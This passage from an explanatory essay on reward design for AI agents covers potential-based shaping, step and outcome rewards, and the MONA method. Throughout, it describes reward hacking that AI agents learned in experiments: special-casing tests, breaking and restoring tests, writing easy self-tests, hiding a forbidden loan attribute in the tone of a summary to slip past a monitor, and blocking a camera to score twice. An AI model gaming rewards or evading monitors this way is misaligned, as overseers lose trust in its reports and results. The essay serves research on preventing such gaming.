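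But when every attempt fails, this rule gives them all zero, and under GRPO the policy learns nothing from them. Step scores would be most useful in this situation, but it is also where a designer has the least evidence that they reward real progress.

### Which is easier to game?

Zheng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both think step rewards are easier to game than rewards for the result, but they disagree about why. Zheng and colleagues argue that outcome reward models are the hardest to game because they rely on checks against the truth. Liu and colleagues point to noisier scores from process reward models (PRMs), possibly because there are too few labels for individual steps. More or better labels should help if Liu and colleagues are right, but if Zheng and colleagues are right, a designer needs a check on the result, which a better PRM will not replace.

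Zheng and colleagues support their ranking with text lengths from Lightman and colleagues' dataset. The standard deviation of length is 71.7 tokens for steps and 50.6 for whole solutions, and they infer that step scores are noisier and so easier to game by writing more. This is weak evidence, because variation in length doesn't show whether longer text scores higher. Their argument about checks against the truth applies to a program that compares answers with a known solution, but an outcome reward model is also a trained model that can be wrong.

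Rahman and colleagues ran experiments that separate these possibilities better. They trained three scorers on the same kind of labels, and policies learned to game all three by appending solved problems. The policy trained on the outcome model took about 400 training steps to collapse, while those trained on the two PRMs reached full reward within 50 to 100 steps. With the rule against extra answers in place, average accuracy on the three sets of problems was as follows.

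| Source of the reward | Checks against a known answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| random rewards | no | 29.7% |
| outcome model | no | 33.5% |
| PRM that only marks steps | no | 34.0% |
| PRM that explains each mark | no | 41.1% |
| comparison with the right answer | yes | 38.0% |

Scoring the steps as well as the result made almost no difference to accuracy, but having the scorer explain its scores made a large difference. Training with the best PRM even worked better than rewarding answers that matched the known ones, possibly because matching gives full reward to a right answer with faulty reasoning, while a PRM can reject it. Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding whichever answer was most common among the policy's own 16 attempts. This reward depends only on the result and uses no trained scorer, yet training collapsed after 150 training steps because the policy learned to give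 the same wrong answer every time.

How easily a reward can be gamed therefore depends less on whether it covers steps or results than on whether the policy can influence the judgement without doing the work. Persuasive wording cannot get a wrong answer past a comparison with a known answer, and a policy can rarely guess the numerical answer to a competition problem. Known answers give less protection when the check covers only part of the task. For example, a patch with a special case for invoice 1047 passes the test for that invoice, and someone who reads the patch will notice the trick sooner than someone who looks only at the test results.

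## Paying for progress towards a goal

Step-quality scores reward steps that look sound. A designer can instead measure how far the work is from the goal before and after each step, and reward the agent for any reduction in that distance. An opening remark then earns no reward, because it brings the work no closer to the goal.

Agents can also exploit rewards for progress, as Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm found in 1998. They wanted a learning agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. It earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost none on the rest.

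The invoicing agent could do the same with tests. Suppose the company gives it 1 point whenever a test starts to pass and deducts nothing when a test stops passing. Repairing the discount bug fixes five failing tests and earns 5 points once. But the agent can also repeatedly break and restore four of the 45 tests that already pass, earning 4 points each time. If the evaluator scores the program after every fifth turn, the agent can do this four times in a 40-turn run, for 16 points. If the evaluator scores it after every turn, the agent can do this 20 times, for 80 points. More frequent scoring therefore strengthens the incentive to break and restore tests, even though every count of passing tests is accurate.

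### Charging for retreat

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to pay for progress without making such loops profitable. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state of the work, such as the count of passing tests. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

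on top of whatever the task already pays. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and each turn of delay multiplies the value of a reward by $\gamma$. This method is called potential-based shaping.

Over a run that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

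Every potential in between appears twice, with a plus sign at the end of one step and a minus sign at the start of the next, so it cancels. If the designer also sets the potential to zero once the run is over, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence where it starts, so shaping changes the total for every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

Here is one loop of breaking and restoring four tests. The last column discounts the second reward by one turn.

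| Step | Tests passing | Gains only | Gains and losses, $\gamma = 1$ | Gains and losses, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent breaks four tests | 45 → 41 | 0 | −4 | −4.41 |
| agent restores them | 41 → 45 | +4 | +4 | +3.51 |
| total | | +4 | 0 | −0.90 |

With discounting, the loop lowers the agent's reward by 0.90, exactly as much as leaving the program alone for two turns.

The cancellation works for any sequence of scores, even unreliable ones. If an erratic reviewer scores an unchanged program 6, then 8, then 6, the agent gains 2 points and then loses them. The designer only has to use the same score for the end of one step and the start of the next.

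Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward might change the optimal policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

### What the guarantee leaves out

If the potential is not reset to zero at the end of the run, it can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose the task gives a reward of 1 for a complete repair and 0 otherwise, there is no discounting, and the potential is 0.2 times the share of the five failing tests that now pass. The agent can write a patch that reliably fixes four of them, or attempt a rewrite that fixes all five with probability 0.1 and otherwise none. Under the task's own reward, the rewrite is better, with an average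 of 0.1 against 0 for the patch. But if the potential keeps its value at the end, the patch earns 0.16 and the rewrite only 0.12 on average. Resetting the potential to zero subtracts 0.16 from the patch's reward and 0.2 from a successful rewrite's, so the rewrite is better again. A designer may prefer the reliable patch, but using the potential to make the agent choose it changes the goal as well as the guidance.

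The guarantee is also about the best policy, and training may stop long before the agent finds it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* studies learners that keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward from each action in each state. For these learners, shaping leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the initial estimates. The potential is therefore a first guess about which states are promising, and a bad guess takes time to correct. If each visit removes a tenth of the error, an estimate that starts 5 points too high takes 16 visits to come within 1 point of the correct value. Devidze accordingly treats invariance (keeping the best policy the same) as separate from informativeness.

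From turn $t$ onwards, the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$ whatever the agent does next. In policy-gradient methods, they therefore act as a baseline, which can make the update less noisy but doesn't change its average direction. If every attempt to fix a bug fails, exact shaping doesn't, on average, push the policy towards the attempts that came close. Under GRPO with a single credit per attempt, shaping has no effect, because every attempt gets the same extra $-\Phi(s_0)$ and subtracting the group mean cancels it. Learning from partial progress with these methods requires departing from exact shaping, for example by keeping the potential at the end or by giving later rewards less weight.

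Finally, shaping preserves the best policy for whatever final reward the designer uses, including one the agent can game. If the final reward is a test result and a special case for invoice 1047 passes the test, the special case is as attractive with shaping as without it. A potential based on the same test may help the agent find that special case sooner.

### Crediting each edit to a program

In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used changes in potential to train agents that repair software. One part of the potential measures whether the agent has found the relevant files. A file counts for 0.2 once its path appears in search results and for 1 once the agent has seen its contents. The count never falls, so reading the file again brings no further reward.

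The other part measures the tests. If $p$ is the share of originally failing tests that now pass, and $b$ the share of originally passing tests that now fail, then

$$\Phi_{\text{tests}} = p - 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[b > 0] - 0.5\,b,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[b > 0]$ is 1 if anything has broken and 0 otherwise. An invoicing patch that fixes three of the five failing tests but breaks four of the 45 others has a potential of $0.6 - 0.1 - 0.044 = 0.456$. The untouched program has a potential of 0. The plain share of tests passed, the reward that failed for Xu and colleagues, would rank the two the other way round.

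A second copy of the program produces these scores by repeating each of the agent's edits and running the tests while the agent keeps working. For ordinary software issues, this delayed each attempt by only about two seconds. Testing took much longer when the agent had to write a whole program from a specification. Each attempt then lasted about half an hour and needed roughly 27 five-minute rounds of tests, or more than two hours of testing, which Cui and colleagues split among four copies.

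An attempt's basic credit, between −1 and 1, depends on how its final test result compares with those of other attempts. Each action receives this credit plus a correction for progress. The correction is the action's own change in potential plus a fifth of each later change, discounted by a further 10% per step. In the potential, tests have a weight of 0.2 and files a weight of 0.05.

Cui and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model and removed parts of the method in turn. The first two columns of numbers show the share of issues solved on two benchmarks, averaged over four attempts at each issue.

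| Version | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns per issue (Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| no progress credit | 59.4% | 34.7% | 115.5 |
| files only | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96.4 |
| tests only | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87.3 |
| no credit for later changes | 61.4% | 38.3% | 94.4 |
| full method | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |

Credit for test results contributed more than credit for finding files. On SWE-bench Verified, the full method also beat Cui and colleagues' own versions of ordinary GRPO (58.2%) and of a method in which a language model grades the run against a rubric (60.5%). They report the best checkpoint of each method, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. The full method and the version without progress credit also gave different rewards to attempts that passed the tests but ran out of turns or context, so progress credit may not explain all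 of the difference in run length.

The method departs from exact shaping in both of the ways described above. It doesn't reset the potential at the end, so a failed attempt can keep up to about 0.25 in progress rewards, and it counts later changes less than immediate ones. These departures let the policy learn from partial progress, but they also mean the original guarantee doesn't apply. Increasing the weights improved performance at first and then reduced it, most sharply for tests. Under exact shaping, no weight would change which policy is best, though a large one could still disrupt learning.

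### When clipping breaks the cancellation

When the agent writes a whole program, Cui and colleagues use the number of passing tests as the potential. They count at most three tests gained or six tests lost in a single step, so that one large edit doesn't dominate the update. The higher limit on losses is meant to penalise damage more strongly. But with these limits, gains and losses no longer cancel when the agent breaks many tests at once and repairs them gradually.

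Suppose one edit breaks twelve tests and each of the next four edits repairs three of them. The last two rows below show credit calculated with Cui and colleagues' formula, before multiplying by the overall weight of 0.1 and without the credit for the final result.

| | No clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| reward for the edit that breaks twelve tests | −12 | −6 |
| reward for the four repairs together | +12 | +12 |
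| total reward | 0 | +6 |
| credit for the edit that breaks the tests | −10.1 | −4.1 |
| credit for the step just before it | −0.49 | +0.59 |

Clipping therefore weakens the telescoping guarantee, although Cui and colleagues say that rewards based on potential differences naturally prevent reward hacking. The damaging edit still gets negative credit, because any edit that breaks six or more tests loses 6 points and all later gains can add at most $0.2 \times 3 \times 9 = 5.4$ to its credit. But a step that prepares the damage can get positive credit, as in the last row, where the credit would have been negative without clipping.

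A more ordinary problem is that clipping rewards the agent for working in small pieces. One edit that makes 30 tests pass earns 3 points, while ten edits that each make three tests pass earn 30. The results show no obvious sign of this. On NL2Repo-Bench, a benchmark for writing whole programs, SWE-MILE scored 33.1 and averaged 90 turns, while ordinary GRPO scored 28.0 and averaged 124. But Cui and colleagues don't compare training with and without clipping, so its effect is unknown. The version for repairing software issues has no clipping, so it doesn't have this problem.

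### Close to the goal but unlikely to reach it

Many tasks have no tests that measure progress along the way. Ng and colleagues showed how to build potentials from the distance to the goal or from subgoals, but an agent can be close to the goal and still be unlikely to reach it.

Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *MileGPO* using ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks through text commands, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. An earlier method, GraphGPO, combines several attempts at a task into a map of the states visited. It then gives an action more credit if the resulting state is fewer steps from success. Qian and colleagues compared different actions taken from the same state early in training. In 54.4% of pairs in ALFWorld and 72.7% in WebShop, both actions led to states at the same distance from success, so GraphGPO gave them equal credit.

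Two states can be equally far from the goal but differ in their chance of success. Suppose four attempts pass through state A and one succeeds, while four others pass through state B and three succeed. If the shortest successful route takes two more steps from either state, A and B get the same distance score, because one lucky attempt is enough to make a state look close to the goal.

MileGPO adds credit for moving towards milestones, which are states reached in successful attempts, and subtracts credit for moving towards traps, which are states reached only in failed attempts. A milestone counts for more if attempts that pass through it succeed more often than average. In the example, B's success rate is 25 percentage points above the average and A's is 25 points below it. The method then checks whether the step into the milestone made progress and whether it did better than other actions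 from the same state.

Qian and colleagues added these parts one at a time to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The figures are success rates, and those for ALFWorld are on unfamiliar tasks.

| Source of step credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| distance only (GraphGPO, rerun) | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| distance and equally weighted milestones | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| milestones weighted by reliability | 90.9% | 77.2% |
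| full method, with local comparisons | 94.6% | 78.6% |

Adding milestones without checking their reliability made the agent slightly worse. A state can appear in successful runs without contributing to success, and rewarding it then gives the agent another misleading target. The benefit in WebShop is also uncertain, because GraphGPO's published success rate of 78.7% is higher than its rate in this rerun and about equal to MileGPO's. In ALFWorld, the full MileGPO method still beats GraphGPO's published rate of 92.7%.

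MileGPO ignores decreases in its potentials, so an agent is not penalized for leaving a milestone and can earn credit for returning. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that this is not policy-invariant shaping. The rule resembles the bicycle's reward, but it is harder to exploit by going in circles. The bicycle agent learned to ride away because doing so led to later rewards. MileGPO's step credit for an action depends only on the next state, so an action that leaves a milestone gets no credit for a later return. The distance term also gives less credit to a step that moves away from the goal.

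### Rewards that keep an agent working

A designer can also wait until the end and reward all the progress at once. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *T1* for an agent that carries out long tasks by typing commands into a terminal. The reward is the number of checks passed at the end, divided by 20. Breaking and restoring a check earns nothing, because only the final count matters. The total is the same as if the designer added reward for each gain and subtracted it for each loss, apart from a constant for the checks that already passed at the start.

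The score depends on the number of checks passed rather than the share, because the harder tasks have more checks. Passing 10 of 20 checks scores 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 scores 0.1. A second network, the critic, predicts the final score from the unfinished run, and each action's credit is the actual final score minus the prediction made before that action. The critic's prediction is therefore a baseline that depends on the state, like the potential in exact shaping.

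This reward gives the agent a reason to keep going. If 20 more turns have a one in ten chance of passing one more check, they raise the expected reward by 0.005. Because turns carry no penalty, the agent gains by taking them. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues saw the number of turns grow out of control. Length penalties did not reliably solve the problem, and with one of them the number still grew beyond 50. In the main run, with 122 billion parameters and no length penalty, the average rose from about 10 turns to 21 and then levelled off.

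The finished model solved 64.0% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 49.4% before reinforcement learning. It also used three times as many turns, averaging 94.4 instead of 31.5. On the hardest tasks, the success rate rose only from 30% to 33%. Some failed attempts lasted hundreds of turns before they ran out of time.

Runs can lengthen for reasons other than rewarding the number of checks passed. Cui and colleagues' agent went from 80 turns to 116 even though its reward depended on complete success, with no credit for progress. In one of Yang and colleagues' training runs, the average rose from 22 turns to 30 because a fault in how the agent summarised its history made it forget completed work and repeat it. Yang and colleagues' results also don't establish how much the test-count reward contributed to the higher score. An earlier run with pass/fail rewards did worse, but it also used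 different training tasks and a different starting model.

*Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) rewards agents for useful work late in a run. The agent gets 1 point if its program passes all the tests. A language model then divides the run into phases and looks for exceptionally valuable work, such as fixing an important hidden bug. If it finds any in the second half of the run, the agent gets another 0.5 points.

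The bonus depends on when the work happens as well as on what it achieves. In a 100-step run, a bug fix at step 45 comes too early to earn the bonus, but the same fix at step 55 earns it. A fix at step 45 also earns it if the agent stops at step 80. An agent could also earn the bonus by introducing a bug early and fixing it later. The judge might notice, since it has a summary of the whole run, but the reward rule doesn't penalize the damage.

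Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, the agent gets the bonus even if the tests fail. They train with GRPO in groups of eight attempts. If all eight fail and one gets the bonus, that attempt gets the same credit as if it had been the only success. The judge's judgment then determines the whole update. Giving the bonus only to attempts that pass the tests would prevent this, but it would also remove the extra signal from groups in which every attempt fails.

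Adding the bonus to a basic version of the training raised the score from 22.7 to 24.6 on FrontierSWE and from 51.3 to 54.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The gains are small, and the benchmarks have only 17 and 89 tasks. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, or whether the agent began to delay its fixes or create bugs to repair. To help tell useful persistence from gaming, researchers could compare when agents trained with and without the bonus make their most valuable changes, and how many of the bugs they fix are ones they introduced.

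## Short-horizon training with far-sighted approval

Even when each interim evaluation is accurate on its own, training can reinforce an early action because it makes a later evaluation easier to satisfy. For example, an agent might introduce a bug and later be rewarded for fixing it, and the judge may be right that the fix was valuable.

Suppose the invoicing company has no hidden tests and asks the agent to write its own. In the first step, the agent writes ten tests from the bug report, and a reviewer scores them as a set from 0 to 1. In the second step, the agent repairs the program, and its reward is the fraction of its own tests that the repair passes. The tests can be thorough, with discounts in several currencies, or easy, all checking the same simple invoice.

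| Tests | Reviewer's mark | Share passed later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| easy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The reviewer correctly prefers the thorough tests, and the repaired program does pass the share of tests shown. But ordinary training adds the two scores, and the total for the easy tests is 0.2 higher, so they become more probable.

Removing noise from either score would only make the agent learn this faster. Scoring more often would strengthen the incentive. If the company ran the tests after each of ten turns of repair work, and the gap stayed at 0.4 each time, the easy tests would lead by 3.8. Potential-based shaping would not help, since it preserves whichever policy earns the most. The company could more than double the weight on the reviewer's mark, but it would need to know how much the easy tests help later on to choose that weight.

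### Crediting an action only with what an overseer foresees

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, proposes to prevent later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. Training is myopic, or short-sighted, because it considers only the current step. The non-myopic approval comes from an overseer, who judges how useful the action will be for the rest of the task.

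If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step, the two methods choose the action at step $t$ to maximise

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary training:} \quad & \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r_t + \sum_{j=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r_j \Big] \\
\text{MONA:} \quad & r^I_t + r^A_t
\end{aligned}
$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's approval. In practice, training goes as follows:

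1. The agent carries out the whole task, so it still meets the situations that its early actions lead to.
2. The designer cuts the run into single steps.
3. Each step gets its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval.
4. The usual update treats each step as if it were a complete run. In the basic policy-gradient update, $r^I_t + r^A_t$ takes the place of $G_t$, the total reward from step $t$ onwards.

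In the invoicing example, the reviewer's mark serves as the approval. The agent now earns 0.9 for choosing thorough tests and 0.7 for choosing easy ones, so training favours the thorough ones. The share of tests passed affects only how the agent learns to write repairs. The reviewer only has to prefer the thorough tests, and doesn't have to detect the trick or even know that easy tests lead to a perfect score later.

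Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using a diagram of which quantities influence which. Under ordinary training, the agent can gain from an action's influence on every later state and reward, whereas under MONA it can gain only from the action's influence on its immediate result, reward and approval. The agent therefore still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current action. The theorem also concerns incentives rather than behaviour, so a policy might still carry out a long trick that it learned in earlier training, or one whose first half happens to win the overseer's approval.

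### Three experiments

The first experiment resembles the invoicing example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A separate copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. Since Gemini was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. They trained the agent on 649 problems and measured the true quality of its programs with tests it never saw.

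Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with each method, using the same scores for both. Ordinary training reached the higher measured reward, but its models wrote tests that were trivial to pass and programs that did worse on the unseen tests. The agent had a strong incentive to write easy tests, because the rating of the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the program. A worthless set of tests lowered the agent's reward by 0.1 compared with a perfect set, and passing one more test out of ten made up the difference.

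It is less clear why MONA led to good tests. A trivial test can be perfectly correct, so a rater that scored only correctness would give the agent no reason to write a harder one. Filan (2025) raised this in a podcast interview with David Lindner, a co-author of the paper. Lindner replied that without an incentive either way, the model would probably keep its initial habits. He also thought the rater had favoured fuller tests without being told to, which he considered a fair imitation of a human who finds ten near-identical tests odd. The team had not tested a rater that scored only correctness. Cutting off later rewards removed the incentive to write easy tests, but the preference for good ones probably came from the rater.

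In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The decision had to ignore one personal characteristic of the applicant, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. The researchers generated synthetic data in which this characteristic always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored the characteristic could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

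Models trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and ordinarily trained models scored higher. The monitor detected almost nothing in either case, with average penalties below 0.002 out of 1. The ordinary models had learned to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on the characteristic, and to use that tone when deciding. When the researchers changed only the characteristic, the ordinary models' reward fell sharply, while the MONA models' stayed about the same. Each method had five runs. In one further run, a sign error rewarded mentions of the characteristic, and the results were almost the same, so the monitor's penalty probably did not drive the model to use tone.

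The third experiment allowed tricks that take more steps. An agent on a 4×4 grid has up to 50 steps to push a box into a hole, which earns 1 point, and it loses 0.01 points per step. The run ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can then push both boxes in and earn the point twice. As approval, Farquhar and colleagues used the exact long-run value of each position for an agent that behaves as intended.

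They varied the optimisation horizon, which is the number of steps whose rewards count towards an action. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. When blocking took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent learned to do it only at longer horizons. The researchers also trained neural networks on the task, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from their released data.

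| Training | One box, as intended | Blocks the camera | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 7.7% | 91.5% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

In two of the three ordinary runs in the original paper, the agent learned to block the camera. MONA also trained this behaviour out of a network that blocked the camera every time at the start of training, so it can remove the behaviour as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

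### Why the approval has to be a forecast

If the invoicing company doubted the reviewer's foresight, it might check it against results. For each set of tests, it could have a frozen copy of the agent write a repair, then add the share of tests passed to the reviewer's mark. The thorough tests would then get an approval of $0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5$ and the easy tests $0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7$, the same totals that caused the problem. The agent would gain as much as before from writing easy tests, because they would help the frozen copy instead of its own later self.

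Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan decisions. They had a frozen model make a decision from each summary and used the result as approval for that summary. The agent learned to encode the forbidden characteristic in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model picked it up without being trained to.

They list six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

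| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What limits it or can go wrong |
|---|---|
| predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | the agent can learn only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | the agent can learn only plans whose value the overseer can see |
| asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | the predictor may foresee a high score without reporting that it comes from a trick |
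| finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score | the agent can nudge the overseer into completing a trick unknowingly |
| lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the score | only tricks that depend on something missing from the simulator go unrewarded |
| lets the agent finish in reality and uses the score | nothing separates this from ordinary training |

A better forecast of the later score therefore does not always produce a better approval. A reviewer who never thinks about the second step gives the two sets of tests 0.9 and 0.7. A second reviewer, who correctly predicts the shares passed but doesn't ask why the easy tests do so well, rates the easy tests higher. A third, who also realises that passing them proves nothing, marks them down again. In the interview, Filan describes the second reviewer as the dangerous case. Lindner accepts this but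 thinks it is rare, because someone who can predict a result that well will usually see how it comes about. Filan's counterexample is an agent that hands the work to another program or company, where the overseer may be confident that the target will be met without knowing how.

### What the agent cannot learn

The overseer's foresight also limits how good the agent can become. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to experts until they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because the overseer would not have approved of it. They expect MONA to achieve less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition. If the measured reward is right, as it is in Go, the agent performs worse and nothing is gained in return.

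The MONA paper argues that an overseer only has to recognise a good action, not invent it. It proves that if the approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn after the action, the trained agent earns at least as much as the expert. If the approval equals a perfect player's expected reward instead, the agent is optimal. But these guarantees only concern measured reward. One way to estimate the expert's expected reward is to run a frozen expert to the end of the task, and doing this brought the trick back in the loan experiment. The theorem shows that MONA can improve on an expert, but not that the improvement is safe.

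How much an agent would lose in practice is an open question. Filan, who follows computer Go, notes that the professionals who saw move 37 took it seriously at once, so a panel of strong players might have approved it. He thinks some of the new opening moves would be harder to approve, because their merit becomes clear only about ten moves later. Lindner expects MONA to allow clearly superhuman performance wherever ideas are easier to judge than to invent, such as in writing research proposals. Filan suggests training a Go program on the forecasts of a good amateur and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. That would measure the loss directly, in a game where the true result is known.

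### Gaming within a step, and gaming the forecast

MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into one step. In the test-writing experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected output for each test. The researchers reduced this with a penalty of 0.002 per character. Ten special cases of 50 characters each would lose 1 point, the full reward for passing all the tests. Lindner argues that a single step leaves less room for deception than ten, and that long runs can take the agent into situations no human understands. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make a step no larger than they can evaluate accurately. This may be a severe restriction for an agent that writes a whole program in one step.

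In 2020, Richard Ngo raised a more general objection to short-sighted training, arguing that an overseer who imagines the future can be fooled by what they imagine. In Filan's retelling, an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer approves because the finished book would sell well, without noticing that it would be propaganda. The best policy under MONA would then still plan far ahead to please the overseer. Lindner agrees but says training is unlikely to find that policy, because training proceeds by small changes and the first ones would already have to look good. Filan answers with a case in which the early changes do look good. An AI system makes a slightly intoxicating chemical, and the overseer approves because they foresee enjoying it and approving later. Lindner objects only that the later reward has leaked into the forecast, and he says his team has no general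 method for preventing such leaks.

A designer might not need to accept the loss if long tricks are easy to see. The company could read a sample of the tests, notice that they all check one invoice, and change the reward. Farquhar and colleagues largely agree. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised more monitoring first. They expect this to stop working when agents find strategies that people can't recognise as bad. They also warn that using a weak monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training can leave the bad strategies it misses, as a weak antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria alive. They would consider MONA even for present systems if a property matters a great deal and the monitor misses some violations.

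### How good the foresight has to be

Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the approval in the gridworld. An agent with a one-step horizon depends heavily on the approval, because the exact forecast differs by only about 0.02 between a step towards the goal and a step away from it. When the errors have a standard deviation of 0.9, the largest amount they report in detail, the better step would get the higher forecast only about 51% of the time. Each position on the grid has a fixed error, so more training doesn't average the errors out.

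A longer horizon can make up for poor foresight, because the agent then learns partly from actual rewards. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, and the researchers could still find one that gave good results without the agent blocking the camera. But lengthening the horizon also brings the method closer to ordinary training. Bad foresight can be worse than none. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it blocked the camera less than it did with very noisy approval.

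A real overseer would probably be a trained model, and Heath, an independent researcher, tested a simple one on the same grid. One classifier estimated the chance that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the chance that it belonged to the camera trick. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

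Errors in the learned approval may have caused this weak learning, but the experiment can't show that. The best run had 1,536 training steps, enough for about 30 full-length attempts, while the runs with perfect approval had about a million steps. Most configurations also had only one run. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of camera-blocking is weak evidence of safety. A fair comparison would train agents with perfect and learned approval for the same number of steps, long enough to see whether the agent with learned approval catches up or starts blocking the camera.

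With MONA, accurate forecasts by the reviewer matter more than frequent scoring. Running the invoicing tests ten times instead of once no longer favours easy tests, because the step in which the agent wrote them receives none of the resulting reward. Dividing the work into smaller steps leaves less room for tricks within each step, but it also requires better forecasts. If the agent submits its ten tests one at a time, the reviewer's preference for thorough tests shrinks from 0.2 for the whole set to about 0.02 per test. A reviewer with a bias of 0.05 towards easy tests in every judgement would still rank the thorough set above the easy one, but would wrongly prefer the easy version of each individual test.

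## What the agent knows about how it is scored

MONA keeps later scores from reinforcing earlier actions, but an agent that sees its scores while it works can still act on them. If a designer uses an interim evaluation in the training update and never shows it to the agent, the policy changes only between batches. If the agent sees the score during the run, the score becomes part of the situation $s_t$ in $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, and the policy can learn to act differently after a good score than after a bad one. Any instructions about grading become part of the situation too.

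An agent that can see its checkpoint scores can go back to an earlier version if its work gets worse. This could have helped in 65 runs of Li and colleagues' benchmark, which finished clearly below an earlier checkpoint. It is less clear whether seeing its scores would make an agent work harder or more honestly. Economists have mostly studied the effect on effort.

### Telling a worker how the first job went

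*The Incentive Effects of Interim Performance Evaluations* (Lizzeri, Meyer and Persico, 1999) considers a worker who does two jobs and can't tell whether the first one succeeded. The employer knows and can choose whether to tell the worker.

Suppose a contractor makes two repairs for the invoicing company. Each repair works with a probability equal to the effort $e$ the contractor puts into it, and the effort costs the contractor $e^2/2$. The company pays 0.2 if only one repair works and 0.8 if both do. If the company doesn't report the first result before the second repair, the contractor's best effort is 0.33 on each. If it does, the contractor puts 0.6 into the second repair after a success and 0.2 after a failure.

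For any given chance of success on the first repair, average effort on the second is the same with or without the report. The report raises effort on the first repair to 0.36 because a contractor who will hear about a success can take advantage of it.

| Report after the first repair | Pay rule | Total effort | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0.2 for one success, 0.8 for two | 0.667 | 0.178 |
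| yes | 0.2 for one success, 0.8 for two | 0.704 | 0.227 |
| no | 1 for two successes, nothing for one | 0.704 | 0.124 |
| yes | cheapest rule for this total effort | 0.704 | 0.226 |

With a fixed pay rule, the report raises effort by 6% and the wage bill by 28%. With the best pay rule for each case, silence is much cheaper, and Lizzeri and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model. A contractor who knew that the first repair had failed would give up under the all-or-nothing rule in the third row, so an employer who reports results must also pay for single successes. (The third row assumes that the contractor, who is indifferent between all equal levels of effort under that rule, chooses the one the company wants.)

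The designer of a learned agent pays no wages, so this argument for withholding the report does not apply. That leaves the comparison in the first two rows, where the report increases effort.

Franz Ostrizek's *Vague by Design* adds a longer-term cost of precise evaluation. What workers learn from it can make them more expensive to motivate. Suppose a worker succeeds 20% of the time without effort. Effort costs the worker 1 and raises that chance by either 20 or 60 percentage points, which are equally likely, and nobody knows which applies. A bonus of 2.5 for success is then just enough to make effort worthwhile, and costs the employer 1.5 on average. If precise evaluation has revealed which increase applies, the bonus must be 5 in the first case and 1.67 in the second, and the employer's average cost rises to 1.67. This is again a cost in wages, so it doesn't carry over to training.

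### When rivals learn who is ahead

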